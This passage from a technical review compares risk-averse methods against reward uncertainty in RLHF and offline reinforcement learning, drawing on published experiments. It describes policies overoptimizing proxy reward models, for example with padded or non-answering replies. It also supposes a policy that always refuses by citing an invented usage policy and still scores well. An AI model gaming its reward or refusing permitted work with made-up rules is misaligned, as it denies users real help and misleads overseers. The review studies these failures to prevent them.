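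The weights jump whenever a different reward function becomes the worst case, and training was sometimes unstable when w was close to 1. In one navigation task, the policy trained with w = 1 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with w = 0.8. Javed and colleagues suspect that the jumps are the cause, but the entropic score, which changes smoothly, gave similar results.

In another task, a simulated robot had to collect trash and stay out of a grey area, which it had to learn from three comparisons between pairs of human-steered runs. The comparisons left it unclear whether simply being in the white area was good. The average reward function gave about as much reward for being there as for collecting trash, and a policy trained on it collected 1.6 pieces per run. PG-BROIL, with w = 0.2 and α = 0.05, collected 8.4 and spent less time in the grey area. Many of the plausible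 reward functions penalised being in the white area, so the policy couldn't do well under all of them by staying there. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, and none of five other methods exceeded 1.7. In both tasks, however, the published results are for the value of w that performed best, and someone without access to the true reward couldn't have chosen w this way.

### Constraining the policy by the reward covariance

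A different line of work keeps the estimated reward as the objective and puts the caution into the limit on how far the policy may move. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, define risk as the probability that the trained policy has a true reward no higher than the reference policy's. They assume that the estimated reward of every response equals the true reward plus an independent normal error with mean zero, and compare two limits on the policy π. One caps the ordinary squared distance from the reference policy π₀. The other caps

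(π − π₀)ᵀ Σ (π − π₀),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. This is the variance of the estimated gain over the reference policy, so the policy can move further where the reward is well known. They prove that the second limit never has the higher risk, provided its size is suitably matched to the first.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024; substantially revised October 2026) proves a stronger result that also allows correlated errors. Of all quadratic limits, the one weighted by Σ has the lowest risk, as long as the policy moves little enough that no response's probability reaches zero.

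An example with two prompts, each with two responses, shows why. In each prompt, moving probability from the worse response to the better one gains 1 point per unit moved. The estimates of these gains, R₁ and R₂, are independent and normal with mean 1 and variances 1 and 9. Under the unweighted limit, the policy moves in proportion to R₁ and R₂, so its true gain is proportional to R₁ + R₂. This sum has mean 2 and variance 10, and is negative with probability 26 per cent. Under the covariance-weighted limit, the moves are proportional to R₁ and R₂/9. Their sum has mean 1.11 and variance 1.11, and is negative with probability 15 per cent. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other weighting makes this probability lower. The size of the limit doesn't affect these probabilities, because it changes the length of the move but not its direction.

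Like the quantile, this definition of risk ignores the size of a loss. This matters little when errors are normally distributed, but it would matter for a reward distribution like Downside's.

The covariance form also solves the baseline problem, because the changes in probability within each prompt sum to zero, so a constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for the prompt cancels. It accounts for hedging too. Moving from always giving C to the even mix of A and B incurs no penalty, because the errors for A and B are perfectly negatively correlated and cancel.

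Both benefits disappear in practice because the experiments keep only the diagonal of Σ, the variance of each response's score. The algorithm therefore scores responses one at a time, although the theory is about the whole policy. The penalty for the same move is then ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, as if the errors for A and B were unrelated. Constants add the same amount to every variance, which makes real differences relatively smaller. For example, constants with a variance of 10 raise variances of 1 and 4 to 11 and 14.

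In the 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with and without the variance weighting for each of seven pairings of a language model with a reward source. The weighted policies had the same average true reward as the unweighted ones, within statistical error, but the variance was 2.5 to 9 times lower. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the risk fell from 29 to 5 per cent, while the smallest improvement in any pairing was from 48 to 41 per cent. Weighting helped less when the variances were more alike, as expected. In six of the seven pairings, a language model gave each response a range of scores, the training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the true reward was defined as the midpoint. Those experiments satisfy the assumption of unbiased errors by construction, so they do not test the effect of errors that all reward models share.

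The revised paper replaces each reward with

(R(x, y) − c_x) / σ²(x, y),

where c_x is the variance-weighted average reward for the prompt, and trains with the usual KL penalty. Dividing by the variance shrinks an uncertain score towards the baseline, while a variance penalty pushes it down without limit. In simulations with 100 responses and a uniform reference policy, the covariance-weighted limit had a risk of 6.7 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the unweighted limit. A variance penalty with λ = 0.1 had a risk of 19.8 per cent, and one with λ = 1 had 33.0 per cent. The errors in these simulations are unbiased, so subtracting the variance only introduces a bias.

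The table gives the risk in full training runs, as a percentage, at the tightest and loosest of five limits on the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Model | Plain training | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Reward divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, tightest | 15.5 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B, loosest | 37.8 | 37.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tightest | 27.7 | 26.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, loosest | 64.3 | 62.3 | 4.7 |

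The Qwen results are striking, but two features of the set-up favour the new method. Each run used one member of a twenty-model ensemble as its reward and the other nineteen only to estimate the variance, whereas Coste and colleagues subtract their penalty from the ensemble mean, which is less noisy than a single model's score. The reward models were also weak. On average, a model agreed with the human choice on only 58.6 per cent of new response pairs, so plain training had an unusually poor signal.

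Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that long responses have such tiny probabilities that any usable step takes a language model outside the range the theorem covers. In simulations far beyond that range, the covariance-weighted limit was still usually safer, but it was riskier in one case out of twenty. The variance-weighted KL penalty used in the 2025 experiments did badly when the reference policy strongly favoured some responses. In the most uneven case, its risk was 37.4 per cent, against 19.4 per cent for the unweighted limit. The variance estimate also has to be good enough. In another simulation, estimating the variance from five models reduced the risk from 3.4 to 2.3 per cent, but estimating it from three raised the risk to 5.2 per cent.

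### Risk over several steps

When a policy takes several steps, the designer must also decide when to apply the rule. Static risk applies it once, to the total reward of the run. Dynamic risk applies it at every step, to the reward at that step plus the risk-adjusted score of what follows.

Static CVaR is time-inconsistent: a plan that is best at the start can stop being best later under the same rule, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose α = 0.5 and a fair coin is tossed. Tails gives 10. Heads leads to a choice between 3 for certain and a gamble that gives 8 or 0 with equal probability. Before the toss, the worst half of the cases is the heads branch, so CVaR is the average reward there. That average is 4 for the gamble and 3 for the certain reward, so the best plan is to gamble. But after heads, the worst half of the gamble is 0, so someone who applies the rule again at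 that point abandons the plan and takes the certain 3.

Nested CVaR, the dynamic version, works backwards. After heads, the gamble scores 0 and the certain reward scores 3, so the agent takes the certain reward. Before the toss, the possible values are therefore 10 and 3, which give a score of 3. This score already assumes the later choice, so the agent has no reason to change the plan. The argument relies on monotonicity, which means that a better choice later never lowers the score at the start. A nested variance penalty can violate this condition. If tails gives 1 and heads offers a choice between 1 and 11, then with λ = 0.5 the plan to take 11 scores −6.5 and the plan to take 1 scores 1, although an agent that reaches the choice will take 11.

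Nested CVaR is consistent, but its extra caution builds up with every step. In the coin example, it scores the gamble at 0, an outcome with a probability of one quarter at the start. Over ten steps with a fair coin at each, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 depends only on the worst of 1,024 equally likely sequences. The nested score also has no simple interpretation in terms of the total reward. The entropic score avoids the conflict because its static and nested versions are the same for undiscounted totals.

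Reward uncertainty adds another complication because the true reward function stays the same throughout the run. Suppose a policy must choose A, B or C twice, without randomising. A followed by B gives a total of 2 under both reward functions. Taking the worst case separately at each step allows a different reward function to be true at each step, so the policy chooses C twice, for a total of 1.6. Planning for the whole run and then reconsidering halfway can be worse still. If the policy considers only the remaining step after choosing A, it chooses C, and the totals are 2.8 under one reward function and 0.8 under the other. To hedge by following A with B, the policy has to keep a running total under each reward function.

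Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found that taking the minimum at each step avoided lava and misleading cells much more reliably than taking it over the whole path. They attribute this to having only a limited sample of reward functions. A whole-path minimum works only if a single sampled function penalises every dangerous kind of cell, while the step-by-step minimum can take each penalty from a different function. The extra caution made up for a poor estimate of the uncertainty, but it also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

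Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use an intermediate approach for uncertainty about the environment. Their algorithm keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each plausible model. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest average utility across the models and updates every model's estimate using that action. Each model therefore stays the same from one step to the next, unlike in the step-by-step worst case. But the algorithm applies the utility function only to future rewards, so it can still miss a hedge that depends on what the policy has already earned.

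A language model that writes one response and gets one reward at the end faces none of these conflicts, because no uncertainty is resolved while it writes. The conflicts arise when a system acts over many steps and receives rewards or new information along the way. Some offline reinforcement learning methods use dynamic risk for such problems.

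## What experiments with language models show

The simplest case for testing these rules is a language model that writes one response and receives one score. Coste and colleagues first did this in 2023, comparing the mean, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty on the same ensembles. Because the worst-case rule is coherent and the variance penalty is not, comparing them is the closest thing to a direct test of the criticism from finance.

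### Five reward models and a gold standard

Paying people to judge millions of responses would cost too much, so Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using a large "gold" reward model instead. It labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, known as proxies, and later graded the results. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the policy, a language model, had 1.4 billion.

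Each ensemble consisted of five proxies, trained on comparisons for 46,000 prompts. Human annotators in real projects agree with one another only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped. They optimised against each ensemble using best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method for language models, for 3,000 updates.

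In best-of-n sampling, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not overoptimize, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules still achieved a better gold score than the average single proxy, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably reduced its final gold score. The cautious ensembles also stayed close to their best score in longer training runs of 10,000 updates.

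With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew during training by a factor of about 2.5 when PPO maximized their mean, but by only about 20 per cent under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Maximizing the mean evidently pushes the policy towards responses on which the proxies disagree. This supports treating disagreement as a warning sign, but it does not show that a high outlier is a more serious warning than a low one.

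Ensembles are also useful in practice because a designer with a single reward model has no easy way of knowing whether it is a good one. Only some of the five proxies led to overoptimization when used alone, and their error on held-out comparisons did not predict which ones. The proxy with the highest error did not lead to overoptimization.

The gold score comes from a larger reward model, so "no overoptimization" here means agreement with that model, which does not guarantee that the answers are correct. Coste and colleagues printed some of the final answers, including several to a question about the airport closest to Seattle. Those that named Seattle-Tacoma and gave a distance put it from 10 to 70 miles away. The 70 came from the policy trained with the variance penalty, though a small policy cannot be expected to know the distance.

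### How much of the gain came from the rule

A percentage gain depends on where the gold score has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues compared the ensemble's response with a single proxy's response and let the gold model pick the better one. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the ensemble made no difference. These are the rates with noisy labels:

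| Method and proxy size | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 57.9 | 59.0 |

Each figure is the average rate against the five single proxies. The standard deviation across those proxies is about 1 point in the first row and 3.5 points in the second.

In best-of-n sampling, averaging five proxies produced almost all of the gain, and the cautious rules added only half a point. Under PPO, averaging was barely better than using a single proxy, and the cautious rules added seven or eight points. With the largest proxies, the variance penalty similarly beat the mean by 1.5 points in best-of-n sampling (73.8 against 72.3) and by about 7 under PPO (63.1 against 56.2). The worst-case rule and the variance penalty differ by about a point at most, well within the spread.

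This also makes the robustness to λ less impressive. Setting λ to 0 gives the mean, and if the mean already wins 57.8 per cent of comparisons, a wide range of small penalties is bound to do about as well in best-of-n sampling. Ensembles of four proxies did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little.

The variance penalty can reject a better option, yet it did no worse than a rule that cannot. One likely reason is that the search had so many options. The best 1 per cent of 12,500 responses is 125 responses. If the penalty wrongly discarded nine in ten of those because one proxy rated them too highly, about a dozen would remain, and the chosen response would be nearly as good. The same mistake does more harm when a system chooses among three or four candidates, as in the running example. An average over 1,000 prompts would also hide occasional bad choices, and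 the researchers did not count how often the penalty rejected a response that all five proxies preferred.

The rules also differed in how cautious they were. For five normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the lowest score is on average 1.16σ below the mean, while a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.5σ² from the mean. The worst-case rule is therefore more cautious when σ is below about 2.3 points, and the variance penalty is more cautious above that. If one rule did better than the other in an experiment, the reason may be how cautious it was rather than whether it was coherent. If they tied, they might still have differed had they been equally cautious.

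### Errors that every model shares

Two months later, a team at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. The team pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each into five reward models, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The proxies of Coste and colleagues had all shared one pretrained model.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed about equally well. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with human choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimising responses against the models revealed differences between them. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model tended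 to overrate its choice, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Larger models had the same problem. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more about how to rank responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

An ensemble whose members share a pretraining run therefore understates the uncertainty about the responses an optimiser finds. Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs gave better policies than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both did better than single models.

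Hahami and colleagues tried four rules: the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation, and the minimum. The minimum did worse overall than the other three. This does not fit the idea that coherent rules should do better, because the mean and the minimum are coherent but the median is not, and with five models the standard-deviation penalty is guaranteed to be monotone only up to 0.5 standard deviations. They suggest that the minimum did poorly because it discards everything except the lowest score, which hurts when the ensemble is small or its members are strongly correlated.

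None of the four rules removed the errors that all members shared. Summarisers wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual consistency and too long when trained for general quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every member gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a formal version of this result. Adding more reward models brings the trained policy closer to the one the true reward would produce, provided the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the one that is best under the biased average.

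The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model, so any bias in that model, such as scoring long answers higher, counted as correct. The Google team used human labels for dialogue and summary quality and read the responses to find faults. It scored the responses with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because that model's errors might resemble the ensemble's, the team added a second judge, a large language model that had not seen the preference data, and showed it each pair of responses in both orders.

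The Google team also objected to how Coste and colleagues plotted their PPO results, which used the reward and KL divergence recorded during training. A policy may pass through a given divergence before it reaches the best reward available at that divergence, so the Google team instead trained a separate policy almost to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. This compares rules more fairly, because a cautious rule may also learn at a different speed.

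### Improving the uncertainty estimate

Most later work on penalties has kept the rule simple and tried to improve the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* builds its ensemble with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a language model and trains a small correction to its weights, in the form of a product BA of two thin matrices. Five corrections can share one frozen model, and in the larger experiment they amounted to 1.25 per cent of its parameters.

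Members that share so much tend to give similar scores, so the method adds a reward for diversity. It stacks the five A matrices on top of one another. The stack's rank ranges from that of a single matrix, if all five are identical, to five times that, if they point in unrelated directions. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so training raises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) as a smooth substitute.

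With a model of 7 billion parameters, the diverse ensemble predicted human choices correctly 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.0 per cent for a plain LoRA ensemble and 68.5 per cent for a single fully trained model. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.485, compared with 0.496 and 0.515 for the other two, so all three were very badly calibrated. Part of this error may come from how the researchers converted scores to probabilities, since they set the largest score difference in the test set to 99 per cent confidence.

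A comparison in the summarisation task, where the same ensemble was the reward with and without a penalty, is more relevant to the choice of rule. Maximising the mean led to clear overoptimisation, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation eliminated it on average over four runs. This is good evidence that caution helps under policy-gradient training. It is not evidence for the variance penalty, because the researchers penalised the standard deviation instead and did not try the worst-case rule. They also warn that the penalty can be too conservative with good responses that lie just outside the training data.

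Zhang and colleagues dispensed with the ensemble. As in the linear reward models described earlier, a response is a vector e and its score is a weighted sum φ·e. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the least favourable weights φ within a confidence region and applies them to the whole policy. Let g be the average vector of the policy's responses minus the average vector of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The policy then maximizes

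φ̂·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

minus the usual KL penalty. Here φ̂ is the estimated weight vector, M summarises the training data and b sets the size of the region. This is a standard-deviation penalty on the policy's advantage over the reference, so it has the benefits of policy-level scoring with a baseline.

The experiments also included a simpler version that penalises each response separately. The comparisons combined GPT-4's judgements with human labels, because GPT-4 alone tended to favour responses based on their position. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, for a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset.

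| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against plain PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| Per-response penalty against ensemble variance penalty | +8.5 | +38 |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | +11.5 | +37 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | +10 | +16 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | +6 | +57 |

The third row supports scoring the whole policy less strongly than it appears to, because most of AdvPO's gain on summaries seems to come from the good reference responses and a smaller part from its treatment of uncertainty. On summaries, AdvPO beat both plain PPO and its own version without reference responses by 57 points. When PPO also received the reference responses, AdvPO's margin over it shrank to 16.

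In the second row, the per-response penalty beat the ensemble variance penalty on both datasets, by more than it beat plain PPO. This suggests that the ensemble variance penalty did no better than ignoring uncertainty. However, win rates against a shared opponent need not predict how two policies would compare directly, and the comparison was uneven. The ensemble used three 3-billion-parameter models, while the per-response penalty used one 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller models also gave poorer estimates of uncertainty. On summaries, their disagreement did not rise steadily as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. The test of the uncertainty estimates included an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but the final comparison between policies did not.

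Some methods measure uncertainty relative to what is typical at that stage of training. The LoRA method subtracts the average uncertainty of all responses seen so far, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* compares each response's score distribution with those of the most recent responses. Subtracting an average does not change which of two responses ranks higher, but it stops the penalty from lowering every reward as training proceeds.

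### Reward models that predict quantiles

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduced the reward model mentioned earlier, whose lower quantiles serve as a cautious training reward. The model uses quantile regression to fit a separate output to each quantile, so the learned distribution can have several peaks, which a mean and a variance cannot describe.

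The training loss for the quantile at level τ is τ for every point by which the prediction is too low and 1 − τ for every point by which it is too high. At τ = 0.1, overestimating a rating by one point adds nine times as much loss as underestimating it by one point. The prediction therefore settles at a level that only a tenth of ratings fall below.

With enough data, this gives the spread of ratings that a response would receive, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about its reward. If half the raters give an answer 2 and the other half give it 8, the quantiles stay far apart no matter how many ratings the designer collects, even though the average rating is known precisely. Conversely, a model may predict a narrow range for a strange response because it has never seen one like it. A low quantile therefore guards against answers that some people dislike, which may be worth doing,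 but it does not reliably guard against errors in the reward model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* starts from a similar model but uses the median as the score instead of a low quantile. The width of a prediction interval determines how much each response influences training. The method calibrates this interval on a separate set of rated responses so that it covers the actual rating about 90 per cent of the time.

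The method modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's mean. In the paper's example, a concise and useful answer gets 8 and a padded, heavily formatted one gets 20. The group's mean is 9, so training discourages the useful answer slightly (−0.15) and strongly encourages the padded one (+1.66). The proposed remedy multiplies each response's deviation by

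signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response),

where the noise variance comes from the width of the interval and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. If a response's noise variance is nine times the signal variance, its influence falls to a tenth.

This is the same kind of shrinkage as in the earlier statistical argument about disagreement, so an uncertain bad score also counts for less.

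The experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings. For each method, the researchers calculated the error on the half of the test responses with the highest confidence. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, the mean squared error was 0.387 for the new method, 0.433 for an ordinary ensemble, and 0.611 for a randomly chosen half. The ranking was the same on the two other datasets, although the size of the gaps varied. On these data, the new method's intervals therefore identify reliable scores better than ensemble disagreement does.

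It is still unclear whether they make a better policy, because the paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work. The calibration also assumes responses like those in the training data, and the policy may move away from them, a limitation noted in the paper. *RewardUQ* likewise ranks uncertainty methods by the accuracy and calibration of their predictions, which helps in choosing an estimate but not in choosing a rule.

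### Later comparisons of the rules

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) again tested both the variance penalty and the worst-case rule, this time as baselines for a new method. The other baselines were plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and a method that stops the learned reward from rising above a chosen limit. The set-up was larger than in the first experiment, with a gold model of 8 billion parameters and a policy of 7 billion. Each ensemble had four reward models, in one of three sizes from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

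Most of the baselines overoptimized. The paper attributes the weakness of ensembles to responses far from the training data, which all the members may overrate. The researchers trained the reward model to also predict the next word in its preference data so that they could find such responses. They called a response unsupported if it contained a word to which the model gave almost no probability. The reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9 per cent of comparisons involving supported responses, but in only 58.1 per cent of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

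The new method assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported word and leaves all other values unchanged. It achieved the highest gold reward at all three sizes and kept the number of unsupported words low. This suggests that checking whether a response resembles the training data can catch errors that disagreement between models misses. By contrast, a variance penalty lowers the scores of even familiar responses when the models disagree about them. But the new method depends on a clear distinction between supported and unsupported words, and it may misclassify words in a good answer written in an unusual style. The researchers also note that gold models are more consistent than people.

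None of the experiments described so far isolates the choice of rule, so they do not settle which rule is best. Coste and colleagues came closest by holding the ensemble fixed, but they tuned λ for the variance penalty, while the worst-case rule has no parameter to tune. Neither they nor the later comparison tested CVaR across reward models, the entropic score or the semideviation. Zhang and colleagues changed the uncertainty estimate along with the rule. The covariance-weighted method of Banerjee and colleagues beat a variance penalty, but it also changes how rewards combine with the limit on the policy.

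A test that isolated the effect of the rule would use the same reward models for every rule and set the parameters so that each rule subtracts the same average amount from the scores of the reference policy's responses. It would then compare true reward at equal KL divergence. The results would also have to include how skewed the scores are, because the standard-deviation penalty and CVaR rank responses alike when scores are roughly normal, so the test would find no difference between them.

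Best-of-n data could test the monotonicity criticism without new training. Coste and colleagues scored 12.5 million responses with both the proxies and the gold model. In data like these, one could look for prompts where the variance penalty picks one response even though all five proxies score another higher. If the gold model usually prefers the rejected response, the financial criticism also applies here. If it usually prefers the penalty's choice, disagreement among the proxies is a warning, and violating monotonicity is justified.

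### Training on the worst responses

Experiments with language models have used CVaR, but for a different purpose. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent rare toxic outputs. Limiting average toxicity is not enough, because many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. The method starts training on all the data and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring responses, so that the policy first learns to write good responses and not merely harmless ones. The resulting policies were more careful with toxic prompts and did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts.

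Liu and colleagues extended this work by training a policy that takes α as an input. Their main experiments use a language model with only 70 million parameters on three tasks: answering without causing harm, completing film reviews in a positive tone, and continuing text without toxicity. The table shows the CVaR of the rewards in the first two tasks at two values of α. Higher CVaR is better.

| Policy | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
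|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One policy with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst tenth of responses greatly improved the lower tail in both tasks. In the harm task, the cautious policy also did better on the broader average (α = 0.8). In the review task, it seems to have lowered that average, but scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.89 could be due to chance.

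These experiments provide no evidence about reward uncertainty, because they treat the scores of one fixed reward model as correct. Suppose that model gives 9 to every refusal that cites an invented usage policy, like those in the judge experiment described earlier. A policy that always refuses in this way has a CVaR of 9 at every α, so it looks safe by this measure however small α is.

The model that supplied the training reward also graded the responses, so the figures in the table cannot detect overoptimization. Liu and colleagues therefore used a separate language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, to rate the responses for safety. In the harm task, it never rated the untrained model above the policy with α as input. Policies trained for one specific α had a slight advantage, winning between 52.5 and 56.4 per cent of comparisons. The improvement is therefore not just an artefact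 of one reward model, though Liu and colleagues still consider human evaluation necessary to confirm it.

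## What experiments in offline reinforcement learning show

Offline reinforcement learning is in one respect a cleaner test of cautious rules than RLHF, because researchers usually know the true reward. After training a policy on the fixed dataset, they can run it in a simulator and add up its rewards, so they don't need a gold reward model. But the uncertainty in these experiments is mostly not about the reward.

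### What the learner does not know

Each entry in an offline dataset records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner sees true rewards and can often work out the reward function from them. It has much less information about where an untried action would lead and how much reward would follow. The analysis in *MOPO* compares two environments with the same reward function but different transitions, although the algorithm also learns a reward model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, likewise treat the reward as known in their theory but learn it in practice.

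Many methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r and s′ are the recorded reward and next state, a′ is the action the policy would take in s′, and γ is the discount factor. If Q overrates a′, the error enters the target and spreads to earlier states, and training collects no new data that could correct it. A fixed reward model that scores finished responses has no such feedback loop, so caution may help less with such a model than these experiments suggest.

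The experiments show whether a rule can stop an optimiser from exploiting estimates on which models disagree, a problem that also arises with reward models. The recorded rewards are correct, so the experiments can't show whether the rule protects against biased human judgements.

### Penalties on states and on values

MOPO simulates short runs from recorded states with an ensemble of learned models and subtracts its penalty λu(s, a) from every predicted reward.

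The guarantee for this penalty uses the policy's true value function V, which gives the expected total reward from each state. Let G be the average V of the next state under the learned model minus the average under the real environment. The policy's return in the learned model exceeds its true return by γ times the expected discounted sum of G over the simulated run. V is unknown, but if no reward is larger than r_max in size, V cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ). G is then at most this bound times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If u is at least as large as that distance, setting λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) ensures that the penalised return never exceeds the true return.

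With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this λ is 99. In practice, u is a heuristic in different units, so designers tune λ. Rigter and colleagues tried λ values of 1 and 5 when they ran MOPO.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that u typically measures the model's uncertainty due to a lack of data. But MOPO calculates u from the spread of next states that each model predicts, which is also wide where the environment is noisy.

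The penalty can violate monotonicity because u measures uncertainty about states, not values. Suppose the models' predictions of where a robot's arm will swing are uncertain, but every model predicts a higher return for swinging it than for standing still. If λ is large enough, the robot will stand still anyway. This is the same mistake as ranking Safe above Upside, and it can occur in MOPO even when every model predicts the same return for the swing.

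The penalty does, however, detect model error fairly well. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several such penalties with the true prediction error and with the distance to the nearest recorded point. The penalties identified large errors well but estimated distance less accurately. Error matters more for this purpose, because a model can predict some unfamiliar transitions accurately.

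Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without a model of the environment. They train K value functions and use the standard deviation U of their estimates as the uncertainty. The target for the k-th function is

r + γ[Qₖ(s′, a′) − βU(s′, a′)].

The penalty applies to the next action because the value functions largely agree about the recorded action. Penalising the immediate reward instead brought no improvement. In RLHF, however, the policy writes new responses during training, so a penalty on the immediate reward does target the uncertainty.

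This penalty alone did not control the values of unrecorded actions. Bai and colleagues therefore also sample actions from the current policy and train each function towards its own estimate minus a multiple of U. The multiple starts large and shrinks as the estimates improve. They train the policy to maximize the lowest of the K estimates, so the method combines a standard-deviation penalty with the worst-case rule.

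An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, apply the worst-case rule to both the value functions and the policy. Their method, SAC-N, extends a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic. It trains N value functions towards the same target, r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) (omitting here a term that rewards varied actions), and trains the policy to maximize the minimum of those functions. For normally distributed estimates, the minimum of 500 functions is on average about 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, twice as far as with ten. In a test with ten functions, the gap between mean and minimum was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training.

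One task needed 500 value functions, and An and colleagues traced this to the functions' gradients. When the functions agree on a recorded action, a small step of length t from that action in direction w changes the j-th estimate by about t(w·gⱼ), where gⱼ is the j-th function's gradient. If all the gradients have the same component along w, the estimates stay equal, so taking their minimum doesn't correct an error they share. Reward-model ensembles fail in the same way when their members share an error. A second method, EDAC, adds a training term that pushes the gradients apart and needs about a tenth as many functions.

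The minimum gives each action a coherent score. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is guaranteed to be coherent only when the multiple is small, up to one third with ten functions. Bai and colleagues got their best results with β between 0.0001 and 0.01, which is small enough that the average of their K targets is monotone in the estimates. Their extra penalty on sampled actions is harder to classify because each update subtracts it again from the current estimate, so the total is not a fixed multiple of U.

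Yu and colleagues list results for all these methods on 15 standard datasets from three simulated robots. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | Rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | penalty on the predicted spread of next states | 53.3 |
| Pessimistic bootstrapping | standard-deviation penalty for values, minimum for the policy | 76.7 |
| SAC-N | minimum | 82.5 |
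| EDAC | minimum, with gradients pushed apart | 82.9 |

The coherent rule did best, but coherence may not be the reason, because the methods also differ in other ways. Only MOPO learns a model of the environment, pessimistic bootstrapping trains on extra sampled actions, and SAC-N may use hundreds of networks. Yu and colleagues treat the minimum and a suitable standard-deviation penalty as roughly equivalent when estimates are normally distributed. They chose the minimum for their method because it was easier to combine with an ensemble.

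### Simulating bad luck

Rigter and colleagues' method, 1R2R, leaves the predicted rewards unchanged and biases the simulated outcomes towards worse ones. It trains seven models of the environment and keeps the best five. At each simulated step, the policy chooses an action and the ensemble produces ten candidate next states. 1R2R ranks the candidates by estimated value, shifts probability towards the worst ones and draws the next state from the new distribution. A standard algorithm then trains the policy on equal parts of recorded and simulated data. Because the simulated outcomes are worse than the models predict, the policy learns to avoid actions whose outcomes vary widely in value.

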